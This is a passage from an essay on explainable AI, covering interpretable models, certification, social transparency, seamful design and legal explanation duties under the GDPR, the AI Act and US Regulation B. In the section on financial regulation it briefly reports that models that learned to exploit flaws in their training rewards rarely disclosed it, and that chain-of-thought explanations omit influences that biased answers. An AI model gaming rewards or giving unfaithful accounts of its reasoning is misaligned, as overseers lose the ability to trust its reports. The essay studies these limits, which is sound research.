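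This provides a way out of the deep-superficial paradox. A simplified account is faithful if changing one of its variables in the real network has the effect the account predicts. Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred Austin from Dallas passed a test like this. Researchers can therefore check a readable explanation against a network even if the explanation doesn't describe every step.

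### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin agrees with Afroogh and colleagues that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but would solve the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin calls it a myth that these models predict less well, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, where simple and complex models often perform about equally.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a much shorter model with similar error rates. This model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

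A short model also reduces the risk of clerical mistakes. If each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 73% with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and about 3% with the three that the CORELS model needs. The model treats young men differently from young women, which may be unfair, but a defendant can see this and object.

Readable models can also help developers improve their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could interpret the models, it found problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

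Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurately interpretable methods perform the same task. Companies have a financial reason to resist, since they would struggle to charge for a model as short as the one CORELS produced. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computation to build.

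This argument is strongest for decisions based on data in tables. Nobody has built a readable language model as capable as the leading chatbots, so Rudin's rule would not stop a student from using a chatbot to summarise a paper. It would stop a bank from letting a chatbot decide who gets a loan if a short scoring formula predicted repayment just as well. The bank could still use a language model to extract figures from payslips and letters, then apply a published formula to them, and applicants could check both.

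### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want verification for black boxes that nobody can replace. Under their proposal, called Interactive AI, experts in a field would help choose the training data, test the system's predictions by agreed procedures and certify its performance. Audits would track its accuracy in different settings, and other qualified people could challenge its outputs. The experts would also work with the system during use, giving it feedback and learning how it behaves. Members of the public would rely on the results the way patients rely on a prescription from a doctor they trust.

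Some critics of explaining black boxes compare AI to the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen). Clinical trials are enough for paracetamol because every tablet contains the same drug, doctors prescribe it for a limited number of purposes, and patients can tell whether their pain has gone. A narrow AI system whose errors quickly become obvious is similar.

People can ask a general chatbot anything, so tests can't cover every prompt it will receive. If testers try 3,000 random prompts and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. But a chatbot that answers a million prompts a day could still make as many as 1,000 serious errors daily. This limit also applies only to prompts like the ones they tested.

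Certified systems can also fail in new conditions. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. More tests on images from the same source would not have revealed the problem, but accuracy could fall sharply with new equipment. Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanation, but writes that even an explainable model would have exposed the problem. Afroogh and colleagues describe a similar problem in models for diagnosing sepsis, which had learned patterns in a hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. They blame explanations for making doctors rely on these models too much, but a certificate based on the same hospital's data could also have made doctors too reliant. Testing at several hospitals would help, and explanations can help testers decide which differences between hospitals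 to test.

A certificate doesn't help much in an individual appeal. If a model is right 95% of the time, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether it was wrong in their case. An expert could decide the case from scratch, which might help the applicant more than any explanation of the model. But this takes time, and an expert who doesn't know what led to the refusal may not know which facts to check.

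Sometimes nobody can verify the answer. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it can count the bad loans it approved but not the good ones it refused. On contested subjects, experts may disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that bias and differing values affect expert judgments about Covid-19 and climate change. They also warn that certification could cause delays and give powerful interests control over who may use AI.

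Their alternative includes some explanation under other names. Among other approaches, they recommend Miller's evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against a hypothesis. For AI agents that choose their own tools, they want tamper-resistant records of what each agent did, which would help people learn why something went wrong. Verification is thus a good substitute for explanations that merely reassure users, but it can't replace explanation in general.

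### When accurate explanations do harm

Martens and colleagues, who include long-standing XAI researchers and practitioners, call explanation vital but warn that it can also cause harm. Some of the harm comes from explanations that are unfaithful or that change each time a method runs, but their examples show that entirely accurate explanations can cause harm too.

In one example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned over $3,000, been in their job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. It doesn't mention that it would also have approved the loan if the applicant had been a man. Both explanations are true of the model, and the bank has chosen the more convenient one. According to Hullman, von Luxburg argued in the 2023 talk that there is little value in trying to guarantee good explanations from a company with no interest in giving its real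 reasons, because different methods give it so many explanations to choose from.

Accurate explanations can also help the wrong people. If a credit card company says that it flagged a payment because the amount was a round number, fraudsters will learn to avoid round numbers. Someone who requests many explanations from a medical system may be able to identify a patient and learn about their health. Explanations also cost money. If each one cost one cent, telling customers why 100 million ordinary transactions a day did not look fraudulent would cost $1 million a day, although few customers would want to know.

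These cases are mostly hypothetical, and Martens and colleagues call for research on how common and serious such harms are. The worries about fraudsters and cost apply to any kind of explanation. An interpretable fraud detector would be even easier to evade if the company published it. Selective explanation, by contrast, is mainly a problem with models that only the company can examine. If the bank published an interpretable model, the applicant could see that it used gender. If the model stayed secret, an independent auditor could still change the gender on a set of applications, rerun them and count how many decisions changed.

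## Explaining how a system is used as well as how its model computes

When nobody can follow a model's computation, Afroogh and colleagues would test the model instead of explaining it. Ehsan and Riedl think there is still plenty to explain, because much of what determines how well an AI system works lies outside its model. This is their main reason for saying XAI is not doomed.

### The argument from use

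An AI model does useful work only when a person chooses the task, writes the input and decides what to do with the output. Ehsan and Riedl call this combination of humans and AI a "human-AI assemblage". Explaining it means explaining why the people act as they do, as well as how the model computes. If the model is closed or too complex to understand, researchers can still explain the human side. In the most extreme case, Ehsan and Riedl write, that may be all that is left to explore.

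The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is modest. The argument shows that some explanations are still possible when a model is closed, but not that they will answer the user's question. Similarly, an airline can fully explain its boarding procedure without explaining why an engine failed.

Ehsan and Riedl measure an explanation's success by its actionability, meaning what a user can do with the information in it. Users might change an input, contest a decision or learn when to use the system. In their view, many explanations failed because they told people things they could already guess, took too much work to verify, or contained nothing people could use.

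Actionability is a better measure than satisfaction, and a bank could test for it. It could give half of its refused applicants reasons for the decision and the other half only the refusal, then count how many in each group later won an appeal or got a loan. However, a false explanation can also prompt action, such as a letter that gives income as the reason for a refusal based on a postcode. Ehsan and Riedl partly allow for this by asking for "informed actions" that serve the user's goals. An action that depends on what the model did is informed only if the explanation is faithful, so actionability can supplement faithfulness but not replace it.

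### What colleagues did with the advice

The first of Ehsan and Riedl's three routes is "social transparency", which records who did what with the AI's advice, when and why, and shows this to users. An organisation can attach such a record to any recommendation, even one from a closed model.

In their example, Aziz sells software and uses an AI tool to price a bid. The tool recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales quotas, costs and what other clients pay. Aziz bids that price, and the client finds it too high and walks out. If the screen had also shown that more than 65% of Aziz's colleagues rejected the tool's price, and that a director called Jess had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic, Aziz would have had a reason to ask about this client's budget before bidding.

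The comment about budgets is more useful than the percentage. A high rejection rate is evidence against the tool only if colleagues reject bad prices more often than good ones. Suppose they reject 80% of prices that are too high and 40% of the rest. A rejection rate of 65% then means that 62.5% of the tool's prices were too high, since 0.625 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.40 = 0.65. But if they reject 65% of both kinds, the overall rate will be 65% no matter how many prices are too high.

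In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed 29 people, eight of them sellers, to explore the idea using a mock-up of the pricing screen. Participants named a price after seeing the tool's $100 recommendation and its technical explanation, and again after seeing what colleagues had done. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, with 26 of the 29 lowering theirs. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

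These figures don't show that the new prices were better, because the scenario had no correct price. If the product cost $60 to supply, the profit on a sale would fall from $50.70 to $13.80, and the lower price would need to be about 3.7 times as likely to win the sale to earn as much. The study also had no comparison group. The colleagues' comments were part of its design, and different comments might have pushed prices up.

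Participants' prices also became much more alike, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Participants may have learned something relevant about the client or just copied their colleagues. Some named groupthink as a risk. A security analyst said that knowing a colleague had made a similar choice "distributes the risk" of being blamed. That could give someone the courage to reject bad advice, but also make them comfortable repeating a colleague's mistake.

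The researchers say they did not design the study to measure the effect of social transparency, and that readers should treat its insights as "formative instead of evaluative". Ehsan and Riedl are less careful when they write that social transparency "helped people calibrate their trust" in the AI's performance. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how often the AI is right, but the pricing tool in the study was imaginary, so it had no record to compare trust with. The interviews do show that people who work with AI want this information and can say how they would use it.

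Participants also worried about colleagues seeing their past performance, and about having to read far more than the three comments in the mock-up. One doubted that busy cancer doctors would write comments at all. Privacy may be the easiest of these problems to deal with. Participants ranked knowing what colleagues had done, and why, well above knowing who they were and when they did it, so a company could probably leave out names without losing much.

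### Smaller questions that people can check

Ehsan and Riedl's second route uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An early version was "rationale generation", in which a system learns from people's explanations how to put an AI's behaviour into words. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to how people can express their thoughts without knowing what their neurons are doing. The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI* describes two user studies in which people found such rationales plausible. But chatbots already produce plausible reasons, and users need help telling which ones to believe.

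A newer version breaks a question into smaller ones. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) gives the example of asking who is the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. The model answers "Barbara Bush". The system then gives the model two simpler questions. The model answers "Neil Bush" when asked who the businessman is, and "Barbara Bush" when asked who Neil Bush's mother is. These answers are consistent with the first one. If the model had named a different founder, the user would have had reason to doubt its first answer.

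Xie and colleagues tested the method on T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They chose 100 questions, half of which the model answered incorrectly, and asked 50 people to judge whether its answers were correct. Each person judged 20 answers under each of five conditions.

| What participants saw with the question | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 58.2% |
| The model's answer and the sub-questions | 56.6% |
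| The model's answer, the sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
| The sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 53.1% |
| The source text, the sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 57.0% |

The full set of information improved people's judgments by 5.3 percentage points compared with the model's answer alone, a small but statistically significant gain. The published figures imply that people accepted about 67% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer and about 55% when they also saw the sub-questions and sub-answers. They accepted right answers about equally often (83% and 82%), so the sub-answers helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

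The benefit depended on good sub-questions. The main experiment used sub-questions from a program that had received hints about the task. When Xie and colleagues tried three automatic systems for writing sub-questions, people judged between 53.1% and 58.3% of answers correctly, no better than when they saw only the answer. Current language models can probably write better sub-questions.

Even with better sub-questions, many warnings would still be false when a model is usually right. T5-Base answered 617 of the full set of 676 questions correctly. It got 14.9% of the sub-questions wrong for those questions and 35.6% for the 59 it answered incorrectly. With two sub-questions per question, that makes 184 wrong sub-answers alongside correct main answers and 42 alongside incorrect ones, so only 19% of the wrong sub-answers came with a wrong main answer. A wrong sub-answer is still a useful sign,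 since only 9% of all the main answers were wrong, but a user who rejected an answer whenever a sub-answer was wrong would usually be rejecting a correct one.

Ehsan and Riedl cite this experiment to show that the method works for large language models. But T5-Base is roughly a thousand times smaller than the models they discuss, and it answered from a text the researchers supplied. A larger model might make fewer mistakes on simple questions, or repeat the same mistake consistently enough to look reliable.

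The method would still work for the student with the false summary, because it needs no access to the network. A system could ask the chatbot how many dimensions the paper's framework has and what they are called. The student could then look for those names in the paper and find that one was missing.

### Showing where design assumptions fail

The third route draws on "seamful design", an approach that shows users selected weak points in a technology. For example, a map of a home's Wi-Fi coverage shows people where the signal is weak so they can sit somewhere else. In an AI system, a seam is a mismatch between what its designers assumed and the conditions in which people use it.

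*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a loan officer called Nadia. Her software rejects Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, and nothing in its list of factors looks wrong. The bank last updated the software in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. A regulatory change in 2021 raised the limit to five. Ahmed has four, so the software rejects him. If Nadia knew about the outdated limit, she could ask for a manual review.

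The researchers propose three steps for finding such problems:

1. The team imagines what could go wrong, such as the software rejecting a good customer.
2. The team asks what it could do to *make* this happen. Members look for causes at six stages, from collecting the data to maintaining the finished system, and write each one down as a gap between expectation and reality. In Ahmed's case, the designers expected a limit of three loans, but the real limit is now five.
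3. The team decides which seams to show. It keeps those that help users act on a recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to their own purposes.

They tried the process with 43 people, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. Only five were loan officers, the intended users of the software. Most of the others were researchers, designers, product managers and data scientists, though Ehsan and Riedl later call the participants "real-world AI users". Together, the participants came up with 85 seams for the loan scenario and chose 47 to show, 35 of which concerned the system's use or maintenance after release. All but one were new to seamful design, so the study is good evidence that people can learn the method quickly.

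It is much weaker evidence that the method improves decisions. Nobody used loan software with these notes in it, and the researchers did not measure whether the notes led to fewer wrongful refusals. Ehsan and Riedl report, based on what participants said after the exercise, that seamful design makes AI easier to explain and gives users more control. Here too, the researchers call their findings formative and ask for studies of how the approach affects users over time.

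Participants suggested stating how many decisions each seam affects, since a fault in 35% of decisions should worry Nadia more than a fault in 10%. They also warned that a product team's sales plans could conflict with an ethics team's wish to disclose seams. The third step lets a company choose what to hide, so it could hide whatever embarrasses it most.

Another objection is that a bank that knows about an outdated limit could correct it instead of warning its staff. Ehsan and colleagues reply that teams can fix many seams once they find them, and that the notes are for those they can't fix immediately, for instance because regulation delays an update. Even then, the bank could automatically send every applicant with four or five loans to manual review, which would protect Ahmed whether or not Nadia read the note.

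### Whether this changes the subject

A critic could object that none of this explains the model's answer. Aziz learns why $100 was the wrong price for the client, but not why the tool recommended it. Ehsan and Riedl would reply that they never limited explanation to the model, and that an answer to "why did the bid fail?" is an explanation too. This is a fair defence of their research, but they would be conceding part of the critic's point. Someone could accept everything they say about Aziz and still think that nobody can explain how large language models reach their answers.

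The objection is weaker where facts outside the model caused its output. For example, the mix of people in the training data can help explain why facial recognition systems mentioned by Ehsan and Riedl made disproportionately many errors on women of colour. The outdated loan limit likewise explains why the software rejected Ahmed, if it was the cause. Nadia can't be sure from the note alone, because the application may have had another weakness. Someone could check by running the application again with three loans instead of four to see whether the software approves it. The bank can use the note to decide what to test, but the test provides an ordinary counterfactual explanation of the model.

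Designers could also apply the idea inside the network. According to *PatchLens* (2026), work on seamful AI has so far dealt with mismatches in how organisations deploy a system. *PatchLens* adapts tools from mechanistic interpretability for non-experts, including activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity to show how the output changes. If non-experts can learn from such tools, Ehsan and Riedl distinguish too sharply between what engineers can learn from inside a model and what everyone else can learn from the context around it.

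Other researchers emphasize use even more. Pafla and colleagues would call a system explainable only if people can probe it, coordinate their work around it and correct it when something goes wrong. *Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) proposes interfaces in which an interpretation emerges as people use the system, and illustrates the idea with an imagined text-to-music program. Both papers are conceptual and don't test whether their proposals help people make better decisions. Pafla and colleagues are also less hopeful about chatbots than Ehsan and Riedl, arguing that many, like the one in their imaginary clinic, fail their standard. Paying more attention to users may therefore show that a chatbot is the wrong tool for a job.

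### One person and a chatbot

Social transparency is designed for organisations. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed people who worked with AI systems shared by several users. Sellers in one company receive comparable advice about the same products and can often find out later whether a bid succeeded. A student using a chatbot alone has no such colleagues. Other students may have asked for a summary of the same paper, but they probably haven't read it either. If 500 of them accepted a false summary, showing that number would make the summary look more reliable.

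Seamful design can help a single user. In the student's case, the false assumption is that people who ask for a summary will notice invented details. A short note could warn that the chatbot sometimes makes up authors' names. But people use general chatbots for so many purposes that no team could list every mismatch. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that teams may be unable to foresee every breakdown of a large-scale AI model before release, and suggest repeating the process afterwards, for example every three months.

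A long list of warnings would also be easy to ignore. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends revealing information that improves understanding and hiding information that distracts from it. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives an example of a well-timed prompt, in which a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis sees similar cases that had different diagnoses. A chatbot could similarly mark only the names, dates and numbers in a summary and offer a sub-question about each. Judging by Xie and colleagues' results, this would help the student only if the sub-questions were well chosen.

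## What the law requires an explanation to do

The law may require a bank to tell applicants why it refused them, even if researchers never agree on how to explain the bank's model. Such duties will sustain demand for explanations, but they don't guarantee that anyone can supply good ones. How hard a duty is to meet depends on whether the bank must explain how the model works internally, the main factors in one decision, or the procedure the bank followed.

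### The GDPR after the Dun & Bradstreet case

The GDPR's duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This duty gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), its ruling for the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract.

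The contract would have cost €10 a month, and Dun & Bradstreet had carried out the credit assessment. When the customer asked for the reasons, the company replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and reported a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found clear signs that the real assessment had reached the opposite conclusion. Another Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the explanation was inadequate. The company gave no further information, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it considered the original information sufficient.

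An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula, and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that the customer could check for consistency. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

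The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful by law. A letter that cites income when the postcode decided the matter would breach this requirement, however convincing it was. Applicants can rarely detect such a breach themselves, but a company that wants to protect trade secrets must now show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that normally let trade secrets override the applicant's right to the information.

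The word "solely" creates the main gap. If a loan officer considers the score and makes the real decision, the bank can argue that this right does not apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act partly fills that gap. Article 86 (2024) gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, so the right can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. The right covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit scoring.

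It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed the main rules for systems on the Annex III list to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* shows, so on its own wording it has applied since August.

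However, the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that until December 2027 it legally has no high-risk system to explain. The Omnibus also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. A private bank that installed a credit model in 2026 and did not significantly redesign it might stay outside Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

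### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific, principal reasons. It cannot simply tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, conclude that this rules out any black box whose main factors nobody can isolate. That reading is reasonable, but it rules out fewer systems than it seems to, because a lender can sometimes isolate the main factors without looking inside the model, by changing one fact at a time and running the model again.

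In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not repeal the regulation. The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons.

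One of them could still make the reasons less useful. The amended regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for disadvantaging a protected group, even unintentionally. An applicant who learns that their postcode counted against them now has one fewer ground for objecting.

### One refusal under three laws

Suppose a bank's model gives everyone 40 points and adds one for each £1,000 of income. It subtracts 10 for each payment missed in the past two years and 5 for certain postcodes. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £30,000, has missed two payments and lives in one of those postcodes scores 40 + 30 − 20 − 5 = 45, so the bank refuses the loan. The table applies each law's wording to this refusal, assuming in the last row that an American lender uses the same model.

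| Law | What the bank could tell the applicant | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the system refuses automatically | The system used your income, payment record and postcode. You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 or with no missed payments. | The formula alone |
| AI Act, if a loan officer decides with the help of the score | The system recommended refusal, mainly because of your missed payments and income. The officer could have overruled it but found no reason to. | A statement that AI assisted the decision |
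| Regulation B | You missed two payments in the past two years, and your income is too low. | A statement that you scored 45 and needed 60 |

These duties differ over the postcode. Without the postcode deduction the applicant would have scored 50 and still been refused, so an American lender could reasonably leave the postcode out of its principal reasons. Under the GDPR, the applicant should be able to tell that the bank used the postcode, which would not be possible from a letter that mentioned only the £45,000.

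Even with a model this simple, the order of the reasons depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with someone who earns £40,000, has missed no payments and lives elsewhere, the applicant lost 20 points for missed payments, 10 for income and 5 for the postcode. Compared with someone who earns £60,000, the applicant lost 30 points for income, which becomes the main reason. Both rankings are correct, so a lender could choose whichever suited it.

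None of the three duties requires the bank to show the applicant a network's internals. The AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems to document their design, logic and parameters, but this requirement has been postponed. Research on a network's internals could help developers write this documentation.

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which existing methods fit these duties best. They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation of a single decision that is faithful, stable and short, but not necessarily complete. They then rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property, converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 1, and averaged them. For Article 86, SHAP came first:

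(1.0 for faithfulness + 0.8 for robustness + 0.6 for brevity) / 3 = 0.80.

Sovrano and colleagues' ratings give DiCE, a method that generates counterfactual explanations, a score of (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.67. SHAP's lead depends on its perfect rating for faithfulness, and the two methods would tie if that rating were 0.6. The perfect rating is hard to reconcile with SHAP's poor results in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. Sovrano and colleagues checked whether their rankings held when the legal weights changed, but not when the ratings themselves changed. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

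### Whether a language model's decisions can meet these duties

The imaginary bank's model has three inputs and a one-line formula. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* that existing methods cannot meet regulators' requirements for financial systems built on language models. They examined six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong.

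They argue by elimination. Exact SHAP scores for every token would take too many runs of the model. LIME can rank the same factors differently each time it explains the same input. Chains of thought leave out influences that mattered. In the cited experiments, only 1 of 426 biased answers mentioned the feature that had biased it. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

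These weaknesses are serious, but they don't establish the conclusion. A lender needs scores only for the facts in an application, not for every token. With ten facts, an exact calculation takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, which is feasible for a disputed decision. The figure of 1 in 426 comes from experiments that Turpin and co-workers published in 2023. The newer models that Young tested disclosed such influences far more often, but still not reliably enough for a letter that must give the real reasons. Most importantly, none of this evidence rules out changing a fact and running the model again.

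Even that test has problems with a language model, however. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations* that a language model can give different outputs for the same input. In the earlier example of a loan prompt with three statements, deleting the missed payments reduced the probability of refusal from 80% to 40%. If the model chose its answer at random with these probabilities, a letter promising approval without the missed payments would be wrong two times in five. The bank could avoid this by always taking the more probable answer, which would be refusal with the missed payments and approval without them.

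The bank will find it harder to be sure that it has tested the right facts. A language model that reads a free-text application may respond to the applicant's name, spelling or tone, and the bank can test only the influences it thinks of. A weaker version of Guo and colleagues' claim therefore holds. When a language model decides from free text, a bank can often find facts that would have changed the decision, but no current method guarantees that it has found the principal reasons. Guo and colleagues call for either better interpretability or limits on how firms use these models, and the second option is available now.

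### Limiting the model or adding other safeguards

One way to limit a language model's role is to have a scoring formula decide on the loan and the language model only draft the letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes between using a language model to translate reasons that another method has found and asking it to infer the reasons itself. It recommends keeping formal attribution methods as the main basis for accountability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* describes firms using such translations for call-centre staff and compliance officers, and warns that the text may be plausible but unfaithful. The language model can also still affect the decision if it reads the applicant's payslips. If it misreads £50,000 as £30,000, it has in effect caused the refusal, so the letter should state the income figure that the formula used.

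A bank that follows Rudin's advice would also use an interpretable model to make its decisions. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the international association of insurance supervisors similarly suggests that insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The second option would let an insurer learn from a complex model without having to explain a customer's premium in terms of it. This is the most convincing reply to Guo and colleagues wherever a simple model predicts about as well as a complex one.

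Where it doesn't, regulators could accept a model that nobody can fully explain and require other protections. In a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may be justified if the model performs better and the firm manages its risks. For example, they suggest an "output floor" for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The floor is a minimum below which the model cannot push the requirement. If the standard method required €100 million and the floor were 70%, the bank would have to hold at least €70 million, however low its model's figure was. This limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody understands the fault.

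Regulators disagree about how much understanding to demand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they could not inspect a model bought from another company. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told firms to treat such a model as unfit for purpose if they did not fully understand it. That rule would affect many firms. In a British survey, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because other companies had supplied it.

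An output floor protects a bank's depositors, but it doesn't help a refused applicant contest the decision. Tests for unequal treatment would protect applicants better, because a regulator can compare approval rates between groups without explaining the model. But the CFPB has just removed the Regulation B test that gave these comparisons much of their legal force. If regulators relax the duty to explain without strengthening the checks on results, applicants will have less protection.

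### Explanations that only look compliant

Guo and colleagues call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". Chung and colleagues fear a "box-ticking" exercise, in which companies buy half-finished explanation tools to reduce their legal risk and regulators gain a false sense of security. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that companies often cite XAI as their only basis for claiming to comply with the law, although purely technical explanations don't give credit applicants knowledge they can act on.

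In the Dun & Bradstreet case, for example, the company's reply mentioned a method and a score, and the city authority accepted it even though the score apparently contradicted the refusal. The customer was still waiting for an adequate explanation more than five years after the Austrian court's ruling. American lenders face a similar temptation, because the CFPB publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the agency said that lenders using AI could not simply rely on that list if its reasons did not accurately reflect the real ones.

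A lender has little incentive to investigate further. If it finds that the postcode decided many refusals, it may face complaints, whereas a plausible letter about income is easy to write and attracts little attention. Legal requirements will therefore encourage lenders to give plausible explanations, whether or not they are true, unless someone with access to the model checks them. A data protection authority could take 200 refusal letters, make the change that each letter said would have led to approval, and run the applications again. If 40 were still refused, the authority would know that a fifth of the letters were false, regardless of which explanation software the lender used.

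## What a realistic research agenda would promise, and to whom

A data protection authority can check a refusal letter by running the application through the model again, because the letter makes a definite claim about the model. Many papers on explanation make no claim that is as easy to check. Moshkovitz and colleagues have drawn up a checklist to change this, and Biecek and Samek want researchers to specify whom an explanation is for before judging it. The resulting agenda is more modest than DARPA's, which was supposed to teach users when a system would fail and when to trust it.

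### A checklist for new papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask five questions about any paper on explainability:

1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to provide, for whom and for what use? Research on counterfactual explanations does.
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim? They cite a review in which one paper in three offered only anecdotes as evidence.
3. Does it test whether the explanations are faithful, in a way that suits their purpose? A convincing picture is not a test.
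4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world? A vague statement that the method "helps trust" does not count.
5. Does it test the method on its intended users in their real setting? If that is impossible, researchers can use a substitute, provided they have shown that it predicts how well people do the real task.

They accept that perhaps no single paper satisfies every point, but earlier work has satisfied each one separately. They also allow an exception to the third point, because someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer may not need a faithful explanation.

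Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their experiment, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another patient who differs in at most two details. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

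(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives scores of 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

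The paper satisfies the first three points. It defines its goal precisely, a score of zero would have refuted its main claim, and its score measures a form of faithfulness. That form is limited, because an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing the computation behind it. The average also hides some bad failures. For the ten models listed in the paper, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

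The paper only partly meets the fourth point. Its questions concern health and business, but they are yes-or-no judgments on rows from standard datasets, and nobody was using the answers. It fails the last point because all the observers were language models.

Hong and Roth (2026) did include people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a "robot's" answer to a general-knowledge question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. The average gain was about 30 percentage points when a weaker model made the predictions and 15 when a stronger one did. The size of the gain therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, which is a good reason to test explanations on the people who will use them.

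Predicting a chatbot's answer is also different from knowing whether to believe it. A patient might correctly predict that a chatbot will say two medicines are safe to take together, without realising that the combination is dangerous.

### Why one explanation rarely serves everyone

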